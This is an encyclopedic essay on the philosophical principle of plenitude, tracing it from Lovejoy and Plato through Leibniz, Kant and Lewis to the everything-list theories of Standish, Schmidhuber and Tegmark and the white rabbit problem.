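# Plenitude: the principle that all possibilities exist, as discussed on the everything-list

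## From Lovejoy's principle to a mailing list about everything

The principle of plenitude is the thesis that everything that could exist does exist, somewhere or at some time. The idea goes back to Plato, but it had no settled name until Arthur Lovejoy, an American historian of ideas, gave it one in the 1930s. The word "Plenitude", usually capitalized, can also refer to the ensemble of all possibilities, which would exist if the principle were true. Subscribers used it this way on the everything-list, an internet mailing list that the computer engineer Wei Dai founded in 1998 to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist. One can ask what the Plenitude would contain, or how an observer inside it should reason, without believing that it exists.

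### Plato's argument and its heirs

In *The Great Chain of Being*, Lovejoy (1936) wrote the history of what he called unit-ideas, the elements from which philosophers assemble their systems. He suspected that historians had often failed to recognise plenitude from one author to the next because nobody had named it. His definition, on page 52, centres on the claim that "no genuine potentiality of being can remain unfulfilled". He added that creation must be as extensive as the productive capacity of a perfect and inexhaustible source, and that a world is better the more things it contains. The central claim involves neither a creator nor value, so a reader can accept it without accepting the other two.

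The argument comes from the *Timaeus*, Plato's dialogue on the origin of the cosmos, which presents it as a myth about a divine craftsman. In the myth, a changing physical world exists in addition to the eternal Ideas, the perfect patterns that physical things copy, because the craftsman is good, and a good being does not begrudge anything its existence. For the same reason, the world must hold every possible kind of thing. Once the immortal beings exist, the craftsman notices that mortals are still missing and gives lesser gods the job of making them, since the universe would be incomplete without them.

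Lovejoy thought Plato could hardly have avoided this conclusion even without the myth. If some Ideas had physical copies and others had none, nothing would explain the selection, and the make-up of the world would be arbitrary. This version of the argument depends only on the premise that there is a reason for what exists and what does not, rather than on any claim about goodness.

Plato was writing about kinds of living thing within a single world. He concluded that there can be only one cosmos, because it copies everything in the model and leaves nothing for a second cosmos to copy. The everything-list also started from an idea of completeness, but its subscribers were thinking of a great many universes.

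Aristotle did not accept any of this, because his God produces nothing. The Unmoved Mover is the good towards which other things strive, and its existence does not explain why they exist or why there are so many kinds of them. Aristotle explicitly rejected the principle in a passage of the *Metaphysics* that Lovejoy quotes: "it is not necessary that everything that is possible should exist in actuality".

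Plato's argument raised a problem about freedom for those who accepted it. If a good source must produce every possible kind of thing, it had no choice about what to produce, and whatever exists had to exist. Lovejoy saw this as a determinism that reached its final form in the *Ethics* of the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza. Spinoza held that everything follows from God's nature as the properties of a triangle follow from its definition, that God leaves out nothing possible, and that nothing could have been otherwise.

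Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, a generation younger, wanted God to have a choice, and he used compossibility to explain how God could have one. Two things are compossible if they can exist together. Some things are possible individually but not together. For example, Anna could win tomorrow's race outright, and so could Boris, but they could not both do so. Possibilities therefore form many complete worlds, each containing only things that can coexist. God chooses the best of these worlds and creates it, while the contents of the others remain possible but never exist.

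Leibniz also held, however, that the best world produces the greatest variety of phenomena from the simplest laws, and a historian looking for abundance will find a good deal of plenitude in that. The strict principle, that every possibility exists, is still false on his account. But compossibility limits only what a single world can contain. Modern versions of the principle avoid the conflict by allowing many universes, so that Anna can win in one and Boris in another.

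Lovejoy also distinguished a static version of the principle, in which the universe is equally full at all times, from a temporalised version, in which it fills up gradually. The young Immanuel Kant held a temporalised version, arguing in 1755 that God had created a primal matter so rich that its combinations would, over eternity, come to include everything that can exist.

### The complaint about the name

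In *Kant on "The Great Chain of Being"*, the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka traced Kant's changes of mind about plenitude and called Lovejoy's label misleading. He formulated the principle as the claim that no possibility can remain unfulfilled through an infinity of time. If no blue swan ever lives, then by this principle blue swans were never possible. Likewise, if p is always true, then not-p never comes about, so not-p is impossible and p is necessary.

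The principle only equates what is possible with what happens at some time, so it doesn't require a rich universe. It can hold either because the world contains a lot or because little is possible. A universe consisting of one unchanging stone would satisfy it if nothing else had been possible. Hintikka remarked that it could as well be a principle of the "Paucity of Possibilities".

With this complaint in mind, Hintikka treated a thinker's attitude to the principle as a clue to how many possibilities that thinker considered. Aristotelians had kept to what nature allowed, but late medieval philosophers began to consider whatever was logically permissible, and they grew disenchanted with the principle. The known universe expanded enormously in the Renaissance, but the range of possibilities had grown even faster, and only a few bold thinkers, such as Giordano Bruno, believed the world was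 big enough to realize them all.

By 1763 Kant had located possibilities in God's thought and separated them from God's will, which left no reason why all of them should come about. In 1770 he rejected the proposition that whatever exists contingently must at some time fail to exist. The principle of plenitude implies that proposition, since a contingent thing could fail to exist, so rejecting the proposition meant rejecting the principle too. Later, in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he narrowed real possibility to what we could experience, and within that range he again accepted a form of the principle.

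Hintikka held that Lovejoy had Plato and Aristotle the wrong way round, because Lovejoy was interested in creation and could not cope with thinkers for whom it mattered little. The sentence from the *Metaphysics* may be weaker evidence for Lovejoy than it looks. Someone who says that a possible thing need not exist may mean only that it need not exist yet, and can still believe that every possibility is eventually realized.

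Hintikka also argued that the principle presupposes a range of possibilities that can be specified independently of what comes about. If God instead decrees what is possible, one can say that God has thereby realised every possibility, or that God could have decreed a different set and so left something undone. The choice between these descriptions is largely a matter of taste. A version without God has a similar difficulty, because "everything possible exists" has no definite content until somebody specifies what counts as possible.

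### Lewis's plenitude of worlds

Philosophers today are likely to associate plenitude with David Lewis, the American philosopher who argued in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986) that possible worlds are as real and concrete as our own, though cut off from us in space and time. For Lewis, plenitude requires that there be enough worlds that every way a world could be is a way that some world is.

That sentence is hard to use because Lewis identified the ways a world could be with the worlds themselves, which reduces it to the triviality that every world is identical with some world. It would be true even if there were only seventeen worlds. Lewis therefore relied on a principle of recombination, which the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell explains in *On the Probability of Plenitude* (2020). According to this principle, for any objects from any worlds, there is a world that contains any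 number of duplicates of all of them, "size and shape permitting". For example, if one world contains a swan and another a volcano, some world has a duplicate of the swan beside a duplicate of the volcano. The proviso is there partly because unrestricted recombination leads to paradoxes about how many things a world can hold.

Lewis's requirement differs from Lovejoy's principle in the meaning of "actual". Lewis used the word to refer to the speaker's own world, much as "here" refers to the speaker's own location. The other worlds exist without anyone having had to create them, but they are not actual relative to ours, and their contents need never appear in our universe, however long it lasts.

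Russell goes further and states the principle without mentioning possibility. His thesis is that reality somewhere contains every pattern of fundamental properties and relations. This avoids circularity, but he still has to say which patterns he means. The unrestricted thesis would require more objects than any set could contain, so he works mainly with patterns of at most countably many objects (no more than there are whole numbers).

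### The everything-list

The everything-list grew out of a January 1998 thread about the "algorithmic complexity of God" on the extropians' mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological progress. One subscriber pointed to a paper by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber on computing all universes. Dai (1998), in *Re: algorithmic complexity of God*, replied that its ideas were similar and complementary to those of the physicist Max Tegmark, although neither man had cited the other. He wrote that the idea that all possible universes exist was probably not new, but that people had only recently realised it had non-trivial implications. He named one predecessor, Marvin Minsky, who had mentioned the idea in *The Society of Mind* without knowing what to make of it. Dai was not sure that the extropians' list was the right place to continue the discussion, and said he would set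 up another.

The invitation went out less than four hours later, on the evening of 15 January. Dai (1998), in *ANNOUNCE*, suggested five questions:

- What is the set of all possible universes?
- What probabilities should I give to the different universes I might be in, before and after I look around?
- Why do we believe that the past and the future are both non-random, but that the future is the more random of the two?
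- Before observing anything, should we expect the universe to have many observers, perhaps infinitely many?
- How can we predict the future and "postdict" the past, and how should we?

He proposed basing the discussion on the papers by Schmidhuber and Tegmark, along with one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the doomsday argument, which uses one's position in the order of human births to estimate how long humanity will last. This agenda differs from Lovejoy's. Only the question about the set of universes would have been familiar to Leibniz, while the others are mostly about what somebody living in such an ensemble should expect to see.

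The discussion was still going nine years later, when Tegmark (2007) wrote to the group in *A sequel to my 1996 "ultimate ensemble theory" paper*. He said that he had never found time to take part, but that the group's interest had encouraged him to continue the work despite discouragement from mainstream academia.

Neither of Dai's founding messages contains the word "plenitude". In November 1999 the mathematician Russell Standish (1999), in *Re: White Rabbits and QM*, posted the abstract of a paper in which he wrote of "an ensemble theory of the universe". The earliest known use of "the Plenitude" is in *Re: The Anthropic Principle Boundary Conditions* (2000), a post of 25 May 2000 that has no author's name in the archive. The word must have been used earlier, because the post quotes messages that already use it as a familiar term. It is unknown who introduced it to the list.

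It is also unknown whether it came from Lovejoy, and no known post on the list credits him. The post of May 2000 does contain an argument very close to the argument from arbitrariness that Lovejoy found behind the *Timaeus*. If the world is rational, the author reasoned, and something exists in one of several possible states for no reason, it must exist in all the others as well, since otherwise there would be a fact that nothing could explain. But the resemblance is poor evidence of borrowing, since anyone who dislikes unexplained facts could arrive at the argument independently. Another subscriber in the same exchange gave the principle under discussion as "Everything not forbidden is mandatory", a slogan from physics that the subscriber credited to Murray Gell-Mann.

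The same author had also tried to prove the Plenitude from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, but gave up when someone objected. He or she still claimed that the theorem makes the mathematical universe infinite, and that the physical Plenitude would be infinite too if it corresponded to the mathematical one.

Lewis is not an obvious source for the word either. Two years later, in *Plurality of Worlds*, Tim May (2002) was still recommending Lewis's book to the list as a little outside the usual reading of most people who thought about many worlds. He described physicists, philosophers and mathematicians who were all working on multiple realities with little contact with one another.

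### Four working concepts

List members took many of their tools from computer science and probability theory, and four concepts recur in what they wrote.

A *bitstring* is a finite or infinite sequence of zeros and ones, such as 0110. There are 2ⁿ bitstrings of length n, so there are sixteen of length four. A long enough bitstring can encode a text, a picture or the state of a physical system, so a set of bitstrings can represent a set of possible worlds.

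A *measure* is a rule that gives each part of a collection a weight, and it replaces counting when the collection is infinite. Counting fails for infinite bitstrings because exactly as many begin with 011 as there are altogether. The uniform measure treats every bit as a fair coin toss, so the strings that begin with 0 have weight 1/2, and those that begin with 011 have weight 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8.

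The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity because a program of a few words can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of around a million bits, because the shortest way to produce it is to write it out. The exact figure depends on the programming language, but switching from one language to another changes it by at most a fixed amount, whatever the string.

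In its weak form, the *anthropic principle* is that "we only observe that which is consistent with our existence", as Standish puts it in *Why Occam's Razor*. Nearly all of space is cold and almost empty, but it should not surprise us that we live on a warm planet with liquid water, because creatures like us could not have arisen in the empty parts. In the strong form, physical reality is the way it is *because* we exist, which sounds as though observers had shaped the cosmos. Standish regards the two forms as equivalent if there are many different universes, because our existence then explains which of them we see without having shaped any of them.

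## Three accounts of what "all possibilities" means

Dai's first question to the list was what the set of all possible universes is, and Standish, Schmidhuber and Tegmark each gave an answer. For Standish, a possibility is an infinite string of bits. For Schmidhuber, it is anything a computer program can produce, and for Tegmark, it is a mathematical structure. The choice matters because a universe in one of these sets may be missing from another.

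### Standish's bitstrings

Standish's Plenitude is the set of all infinite bitstrings, with the uniform measure. He calls the strings descriptions, although none means anything until an observer attaches a meaning to it.

Standish's case for starting here is that the complete set contains no information. Suppose we require a string to begin with 011. This specifies three bits, and the strings that qualify have a measure of 1/8. The information in a set of measure m is −log₂ m, and −log₂(1/8) = 3. If we drop the requirement on the third bit, the measure doubles to 1/4 and the information falls to two bits. If we drop every requirement, we are left with the whole set, which has a measure of 1 and information of −log₂ 1, or 0. Standish concludes that the set is "ontologically equivalent to Nothing", because neither requires anyone to specify any bits.

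This is one reason Standish called his book *Theory of Nothing* (2006). He gives another on his website, HPCoders. The more a scientific theory includes, the less it predicts without extra assumptions, so the ultimate theory of everything is a theory of nothing. He thinks his own theory still makes some predictions because it also assumes the anthropic principle. One reader, Austin Torney, responded with a poem about Borges's library, which holds every possible book, and a little hut next door said to hold the same information.

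### Schmidhuber's programs

A universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, would produce Schmidhuber's ensemble by running every program. Some of the outputs will be universes with observers in them. Schmidhuber called whoever or whatever runs the programs the "Great Programmer".

Running the programs one after another would not work. Some programs never stop, and the first of these would hold up all the rest. Nor can one leave them out, since Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them in advance. A dovetailer gets round this by interleaving the programs. In each round it starts one new program and advances every program already running by one step:

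| Round | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 1 | | |
| 2 | step 2 | step 1 | |
| 3 | step 3 | step 2 | step 1 |

The dovetailer starts program k in round k and runs step s of that program in round k + s − 1. Every step of every program therefore runs after a finite wait, even though the whole job never ends. The dovetailer itself needs only a few lines of code.

In April 2007 Schmidhuber wrote to Tegmark about how their two theories were related, and copied the letter to Dai's list. He complained that Tegmark had cited him as if he were interested only in programs that halt. His 1997 paper had already stressed programs that don't halt, and a 2000 paper was largely about them. He counted a universe as describable if some finite program writes out its description so that every initial stretch eventually stops changing. The program may run forever, and no one has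 to know when a given stretch has stopped changing.

Schmidhuber's ensemble includes, for example, the infinite string whose nth bit is 1 if program n halts and 0 if it does not. No program can print the string's bits one by one without revising them, because that would solve the halting problem. But a dovetailer can start with all zeros and change the nth bit to 1 when program n halts. Each bit changes at most once, so every initial stretch eventually stops changing, as the ensemble requires.

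Schmidhuber had two main reasons for preferring programs to mathematical structures in general. First, nobody can give infinitely many structures the same positive probability, since the total would be infinite. Programs have lengths, which provide a natural way to give some universes more weight than others. Second, he doubted that anything beyond finite description exists. Physicists have calculated with continuous quantities for centuries, he pointed out, but they have only ever manipulated finite strings of symbols.

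Schmidhuber's ensemble is therefore much smaller than Standish's. There are only as many programs as whole numbers, but there are as many infinite bitstrings as real numbers, so no program can list all the strings. Under the uniform measure, the strings that Schmidhuber's programs generate have a combined weight of zero. Standish assumes that all the strings exist, without a procedure for generating them, so he needs no computer to produce or interpret them. He thinks that Schmidhuber's given machine is an assumption on a par with a final set of physical equations.

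### Tegmark's structures

In *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?*, the 1997 paper that Dai proposed for discussion, Tegmark supposed that the physical world is a mathematical structure and asked which structures exist physically. The answer "none" is plainly false. If the answer is "some", we have to explain what is special about those structures. We would need to say, for example, why there is a world in which a proton has about 1,836 times the mass of an electron but none in which the ratio is 1,996, or why there is one with three dimensions of space and one of time rather than seventeen and five. Tegmark chose "all", which leaves no selection to explain. Lovejoy found the same reasoning behind the *Timaeus*, and Tegmark described his own view as a form of radical Platonism.

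His only postulate is that mathematical existence and physical existence are the same. He adopted David Hilbert's criterion for mathematical existence, which is freedom from contradiction. A formal system consists of symbols, rules for combining them into formulas, and rules for deciding which formulas are theorems. If both a formula and its negation are theorems, every formula becomes a theorem and the system is worthless. A structure exists physically if any self-aware parts of it experience their world as real. On this definition, it makes no practical difference whether worlds without observers exist.

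Tegmark also thought that observation could refute the theory. If every structure exists, our observations should be typical of what observers see. Space could consistently have any number of dimensions, so three is not at all typical of possible spaces. This would count against the theory if observers could live in spaces with more than three dimensions, but Tegmark argued that they cannot, partly because such spaces do not allow stable atoms.

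In *The Mathematical Universe* (2007), Tegmark argued for the supposition he had started from in his 1997 paper. If there is an external reality completely independent of humans, a complete description of it must make sense without human concepts, which he called "baggage". Removing words such as "particle" leaves a set of abstract entities with relations between them, which mathematicians call a structure. He concluded that if nothing in reality is missing from the structure, reality is that structure.

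This argument concerns what our world is, so someone could accept every step and still believe in only one universe. Tegmark needs the point about arbitrary selection to conclude that all the others exist. Many people will also resist the last step, from saying that a structure completely describes the world to saying that the world is that structure. Schmidhuber doubted that a structure "just exists", since other people may see the same symbols as heaps of chalk on a blackboard. He also thought that a structure without baggage was as impossible as a computer without an instruction set, but he did not consider this a serious problem because translating between systems often changes little.

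Tegmark later narrowed his ensemble. According to the philosophy blog Rationally Speaking (2013), Mark Alford had objected in a debate with Tegmark that mathematics cannot both be "out there" and consist of formal systems. Kurt Gödel had shown that a consistent formal system leaves some statements undecided if it can express arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. Tegmark replied that perhaps only structures without undecidable statements exist physically. The 2007 paper contains a version of this restriction, the computable universe hypothesis, which admits only structures whose relations can be computed in a finite number of steps.

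Schmidhuber thought Tegmark didn't need to restrict his ensemble to computations that halt. We can build a computer in our universe and ask which of its programs will halt, and no halting program can answer that question in every case. "So what?" Schmidhuber wrote, since this will not destroy the universe. Observers can ask undecidable questions in a universe whose development is computable. Tegmark's restriction excluded many universes that Schmidhuber could describe, so his ensemble was smaller than Schmidhuber's.

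### How far the ensembles overlap

Standish argued that Tegmark's ensemble and Schmidhuber's each contain the other. A bitstring can encode the axioms of any consistent formal system, and a program can apply the system's rules of inference to list its theorems, dovetailing if there are infinitely many axioms. Every structure in Tegmark's ensemble therefore corresponds to a program in Schmidhuber's. Conversely, Schmidhuber's whole ensemble is a consistent mathematical structure, so it is a single member of Tegmark's.

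An infinite collection can contain copies of itself without paradox. The dovetailer runs every program, including itself, and that copy runs every program again. Schmidhuber had already noted that the Great Programmer exists many times over in his ensemble, and Standish concluded that the same is true of Tegmark's.

Standish conceded in a footnote that he was counting only formal systems whose theorems a program can list, and that these are just part of mathematics. He leaves out, for example, the set of all true statements of arithmetic, because Gödel's theorem implies that no program can list exactly those statements. He considered the restriction in the spirit of Tegmark's proposal, and it is in the spirit of the later, computable version. But it assumes much of what Schmidhuber would have to prove to someone who believes in the rest of mathematics.

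A list of theorems about a structure is also not obviously the structure itself. Schmidhuber's letter mentions a theorem that any theory in standard first-order logic that is true of an uncountable structure, such as the real numbers, is also true of some countable one. The same list of theorems can therefore fit two different structures, and the program that prints the list does not determine which of them exists.

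All three ensembles are far larger than the one in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every measurement outcome that the theory allows occurs in some branch of the universe. Every branch comes from the same quantum state and obeys the same law, the Schrödinger equation, so many-worlds gives no reason to think that a world violating that equation exists. In Tegmark's ensemble, the entire many-branched universe is one structure among countless others with different laws. Evidence for many-worlds would make it easier to believe that reality is larger than it looks, but it would not show that every possibility exists.

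### What an ensemble costs

Tegmark's reason for believing in so much is that a whole ensemble can be simpler than one of its members. A very short program can print all the positive integers, because it only has to start at 1 and keep adding 1. A program that prints one particular integer of a billion digits will usually need about 3.3 billion bits, since most such integers have no pattern to exploit. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs are more than ten bits shorter than n bits, so fewer than one n-bit string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits. Tegmark reasons in the same way about universes. A description of a set of equations and all their solutions is shorter than one that also gives the exact initial conditions needed to pick out a single solution.

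Standish's figure of zero is the extreme case of this, but it depends on how he measures information. The whole of any ensemble with probabilities has measure 1, so its information is −log₂ 1 = 0. This would be true even if only two universes existed, each with a weight of 1/2. The figure measures how much we must specify to select something from a space of possibilities. It leaves out the information needed to specify the space itself, which Standish takes to be infinitely long strings of two symbols, with equal weights.

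Standish has a fair reply to part of this. The two symbols are only notation, because bits can encode any other finite alphabet, and he has not put any laws into the strings. Someone who believes in only two universes has to exclude all the others, and that exclusion would count as information within a larger space. But this does not explain why any strings exist. Standish says he merely assumes that they do.

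Simplicity also does not favour everything over nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a test in which every question has the form "Does x exist?" The rule "Always answer no!" is as short as a rule could be, and "always answer yes" is no shorter. We reject the first rule because we know that something exists. That is also a reason to take Standish's equivalence only as a claim about information.

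In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2010), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter raised a more damaging objection. He wrote the natural numbers in binary and joined them into one endless string, 11011100101110111... Every finite pattern occurs somewhere in it. If our observable universe has a finite description, the string contains that description too, so the string is in a sense a perfect theory of everything, and a tiny program generates it.

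To predict anything, however, we have to know where in the string we are. Let u be the bitstring that describes our universe. Read as a binary number, u also gives its own position in the sequence, so its address is as long as the description. More generally, a program for the ensemble and an address within it can't have a combined length less than the Kolmogorov complexity of our universe, apart from a small constant. If the program is shorter than that, the address has to make up the difference. Hutter called such a theory "rather a theory of nothing than a theory of everything", and unlike Standish he meant this as a criticism.

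Schmidhuber's ensemble does better than the string of numbers because our address in it is a program that generates our universe, which may be quite short if the universe has simple laws. But finding that program is as hard as finding a conventional theory of physics, so Hutter concluded that we "have not gained much". He proposed that a complete theory should include the observer's location, and that its length should count when we compare theories.

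Tegmark could answer that we do not need to know exactly which structure we inhabit. In his 1997 paper, he treats this ignorance like an experimenter's ignorance of the exact strength of gravity. We rule out the structures that conflict with what we have seen and calculate probabilities from the rest. This is a good answer for prediction, but it requires weights for the structures, which the economy argument does not supply.

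Bruno Marchal, a long-standing member of Dai's list, thought that Hutter's kind of address might not exist. Replying to Schmidhuber in 2007, he argued that if a computer could run a mind, infinitely many computations would pass through that mind's present state, so the person would not belong to any single universe. If Marchal is right, his argument also counts against Schmidhuber and Tegmark, whom he accused of assuming that each mind belongs to one world.

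### Whether there is a totality at all

A logician might object that "everything" cannot be a collection. Rescher and Grim make this argument about facts in *Plenum Theory*. Suppose there is a set of all facts. For each set of facts there is a separate fact, such as the fact that it contains exactly the members it does. But Georg Cantor proved that a set always has more subsets than members. Three facts, for example, form eight sets, counting the empty one. So there would be more facts than the set of all facts contains, which is a contradiction.

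Rescher and Grim accept that there is a totality of facts but conclude that it is not a set. They propose to call it a plenum, a collection with a distinct member corresponding to each of its sub-collections. Any attempt to list a plenum's members generates more of them, so it is never complete in the way a set is. It may also be indeterminate whether some things belong to it. Cantor had called such totalities "inconsistent" in a letter of 1899, and Rescher and Grim reply that he was begging the question.

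None of the three ensembles has to be a plenum, because each restricts "all". Standish's infinite bitstrings form an ordinary set, and a collection of strings does not have to correspond to a further string. Schmidhuber's programs form an even smaller set. Tegmark avoids Cantor's problem if he keeps to computable structures, or to formal systems with finitely many symbols, but he faces it if he includes all mathematical structures, since every set could serve as the basis of another structure. With these restrictions, anyone who defends the Plenitude because leaving things out would be arbitrary has to explain why it is not arbitrary to leave out the uncomputable, or whatever no bitstring can describe.

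### The Astral Codex Ten debate

Tegmark's version drew new critics in early 2025, when the blogger Scott Alexander used it against arguments for God. His post *Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence* dates the hypothesis to about 2014, seventeen years too late, but presents it accurately enough. If all mathematical objects exist necessarily, there is no need to ask why there is something rather than nothing. And if life is possible only with certain physical constants, observers will find themselves where the constants have those values. Alexander claimed only that an alternative explanation is enough to spoil a proof, even if nobody has shown the alternative to be true.

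In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe*, a commenter called Xpym objected that mathematical objects are necessary only within a game whose axioms we have chosen, and that their existence outside our minds is a large extra assumption. Alexander answered that possible things need nothing added to make them exist. He argued that we can confidently say the people in a possible world are conscious, just as we can say unicorns have one horn although there are no unicorns. The comparison does not help him much, because Xpym could reply that consciousness which belongs only to a description is no more real than the unicorn's horn.

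The philosopher Kenny Easwaran compared Tegmark's hypothesis with Lewis's possible worlds and with the "plenitudinous platonism" of Mark Balaguer, who argued in 1998 that every mathematical object that could exist does exist. Unlike Balaguer's abstract objects, Tegmark's include us. Easwaran added that nobody had a clear conception of "every consistent mathematical theory" before twentieth-century logic.

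The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued that the simplest form of Tegmark's view is that all structures exist, and that giving more weight to the simpler ones is an ad hoc addition. Without that weighting, he thought, there would be as many deceived observers as undeceived ones, even if deception were rare, because both groups would be infinite. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten replied that this confuses the size of an infinite set with probability. Two rectangles contain equally many points even if one has twice the area of the other. Assigning probabilities requires choosing a measure first.

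Alexander added that every theory with infinitely many observers needs such a choice, including Bulldog's own theory, in which God creates them. This answers the charge that Tegmark's defenders are making a special exception for themselves. But the weighting is still an added assumption, and a theory that needs a measure over all structures is no longer quite the theory without free parameters that Tegmark described in 1997.

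Alexander admitted that he did not know how to define simplicity. Shorter programs are simpler, but only relative to a programming language, and one could design a language in which the single bit 1 stands for the Harry Potter universe. Schmidhuber had told Tegmark in 2007 that the choice of language changes the weights only by a constant factor. But if each extra bit of program halves a universe's weight, and translating between two languages takes a 1,000-bit program, that factor can be as large as 2¹⁰⁰⁰. A bound that large is little help in working out which of two universes has the greater weight.

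## Why an observer in the Plenitude would see an orderly world

If every possibility exists, some world matches ours in every detail until noon tomorrow, when a white rabbit flies past the window. In another, gravity stops at noon, and in a great many more the sky turns to static. The people in these worlds have the same memories and physics textbooks as we do, so they all expect an ordinary afternoon, and nearly all of them seem bound to be wrong.

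Standish traces this objection to the philosopher John Leslie, who called it the "failure of induction" in 1989. List members called it the white rabbit problem, which Standish takes to be an allusion to Lewis Carroll.

If all possible histories count equally, an orderly world is unlikely to stay orderly. If a world's history so far is 010101... and twenty more bits are to come, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways for it to continue, and only one keeps up the alternation. Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, accepted that in most universes the past is no guide to the future. He thought we could still expect to live in a regular one, provided that universes have unequal weights. He used the universal prior, which weights a universe by the chance that a computer fed with random symbols would produce it. Random symbols are more likely to form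 a short program than a long one, and short programs can produce regular universes, so a regular universe gets far more weight than an irregular one. Standish wanted the same result without assuming a computer.

### From ignored bits to Occam's razor

In the 14 July post *White Rabbits, Measure and Max*, Standish (1999) proposed that every string in the ensemble is infinite but only its first n bits carry information about a world. The rest are "don't care" bits, which can take any value without making a difference. Under the uniform measure, which weights all strings equally, a world specified by n bits therefore has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ.

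In *Why Occam's Razor*, it is the observer who ignores the remaining bits. Standish models an observer as a map O from infinite strings to meanings, which he labels with whole numbers. An observer has to arrive at a meaning in a finite time, so it can read only finitely many bits. Strings that differ only in the bits it ignores have the same meaning, and Standish counts them as one. The weight of a meaning s is:

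P_O(s) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over every p for which O(p) = s

Here p is a run of bits the observer reads before arriving at s, and |p| is the number of bits in it. The term 2^(−|p|) is the fraction of infinite strings that begin with p. The formula adds these fractions because different beginnings can have the same meaning. For example, if an observer arrives at s after reading either 10 or 011, then P_O(s) = 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. Standish defines the complexity of a description as −log₂ P_O(s), which is about 1.4 bits in the example. For an observer that can run any program, this complexity differs from the Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant.

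A world that takes 10 bits to specify has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of 2⁻³⁰. The simpler world therefore outweighs the other by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million.

Standish then adds the self-sampling assumption, which here means that we should expect to be in one of the heaviest worlds that contain observers. These are the simplest worlds that contain observers, which would explain why Occam's razor, the preference for simple theories, works so well in science. A universe can also be too simple for anything in it to learn or observe, like Schmidhuber's example of one whose entire history is a row of commas. Standish therefore predicts in his post that a universe with observers will have simple laws followed by a long evolution, because observers take a lot of computation to produce even from a short description.

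However, the weights depend on O, and for some conceivable observer the ten-bit world would be the one with flying rabbits. Standish avoids choosing a computer, but he has to assume that observers interpret strings roughly as we do.

### Malcolm's difficulty

Alastair Malcolm replied on Dai's list the same day. He had looked at a similar idea and ended up in a "quagmire", because the comparison between simple and complicated worlds also depends on how many complicated ones there are. Suppose our world takes n bits to specify, while the contrived worlds that resemble it take m bits on average. Each contrived world has less weight than ours by a factor of 2ᵐ⁻ⁿ, so we can expect to be in the regular world only if there are fewer than 2ᵐ⁻ⁿ contrived ones.

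In the example above, about a million thirty-bit worlds would together weigh as much as the single ten-bit world. There are more than a billion (2³⁰) strings of thirty bits, and those that don't begin with the simple world's ten bits have a combined weight of 1,023/1,024. If each of them specified a disorderly world with observers in it, disorder would be 1,023 times as likely as order.

Malcolm thought visible deviations might be few enough to ignore, since a person can notice only so many things in a lifetime. He worried more about invisible ones, such as rabbits under the floorboards or in the Andromeda galaxy. These take longer strings to specify, but there are so many of them that together they might dominate.

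Standish replied on Dai's list. He imagined a contrived world as our world's program with a bug that makes it keep reading into the "don't care" bits. He granted that this world would have the same measure as ours. But the extra bits are random, so they would nearly always produce noise, and we usually wouldn't recognise that anything was wrong. A flying rabbit would require a very special pattern of about 10²³ bits, Standish guessed, because a rabbit that no physical process produced has no shorter description. The chance of seeing one would then be 2 to the power of −10²³.

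Malcolm had thought that rabbits must eventually prevail, however rare they were, because a different one could appear in each new stretch of an infinite string. He imagined a rabbit in one of every 10¹⁰⁰ segments, each 10²⁴ bits long. In a message to Dai's list on 17 July, he withdrew his conclusion for the case in which only finitely many different rabbits are visible to us, since they would be spread infinitely thinly along the string. He wrote that Standish "may just have come up with the solution!" Observers also see only a finite part of the string. Someone who read a billion of Malcolm's segments in a lifetime would have about one chance in 10⁹¹ of meeting a rabbit, even if the whole string contained infinitely many.

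Standish credits this exchange in his paper and replaces the buggy program with a claim about perception. Our ancestors had to tell a lion from a lion-shaped rock quickly and on poor evidence, so evolution made us robust to errors. We treat each simple description and the random variants around it as the same thing. Artificial neural networks also have this robustness, but Turing machines generally lack it, since changing one bit of the input can change the output completely.

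This answers part of Malcolm's difficulty. If no observer can tell apart the million or so thirty-bit strings that begin with the same ten bits, they all count as the simple world, and most of their noise will not look like a rabbit. But the strings that begin differently still have 1,023/1,024 of the weight. Standish's argument requires that most of them either contain no observers or look simple too, and he shows neither. In his July reply, he had asked how many buggy programs work well enough to support consciousness, compared with correct ones, but Malcolm did not address the question.

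A world could be orderly in everyday life but produce random readings in laboratories, and its physicists would certainly notice. The appeal to evolution does not exclude such worlds, because natural selection requires some regularities to last for many generations but does not require everything a physicist might measure to be regular.

Standish's argument also has a gap about the future, because under the uniform measure the bits an observer has already read carry no information about the bits to come. If the observer learns what happens tomorrow by reading more bits, yesterday's pattern has no tendency to continue. Standish gets an orderly future only if the first n bits already contain a law that determines it, as a program determines its output. This brings him closer to Schmidhuber than he intended. The physicist Markus Müller later took the observer as the starting point for physics.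 In *Law without law*, he tried to derive physical laws from the states of observers using algorithmic information theory, the field that includes Kolmogorov complexity.

### What a rabbit costs

Standish had earlier used rabbits as his example, but in the paper he used a dragon. He reasoned that a description of air molecules coming together as a fire-breathing dragon would have to specify the states of about 10³⁰ molecules. The big bang and the laws of physics take very little information to describe by comparison. Even at one bit per molecule, adding the dragon would reduce a world's weight by a factor of 2 to the power of 10³⁰.

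A dragon made of molecules would take that much description, but a description might only need to make somebody see a dragon. On Dai's list in March 2011, a subscriber who posted as Digital Physics pointed out that many video games draw white rabbits with programs that are both short and fast. Marchal replied that a sustained human hallucination of a rabbit "is another matter", and that this was the case a measure had to deal with. He did not estimate how long a description it would need. Digital Physics, who had searched the archive and found it full of unexplained terminology, asked which earlier messages justified the claim.

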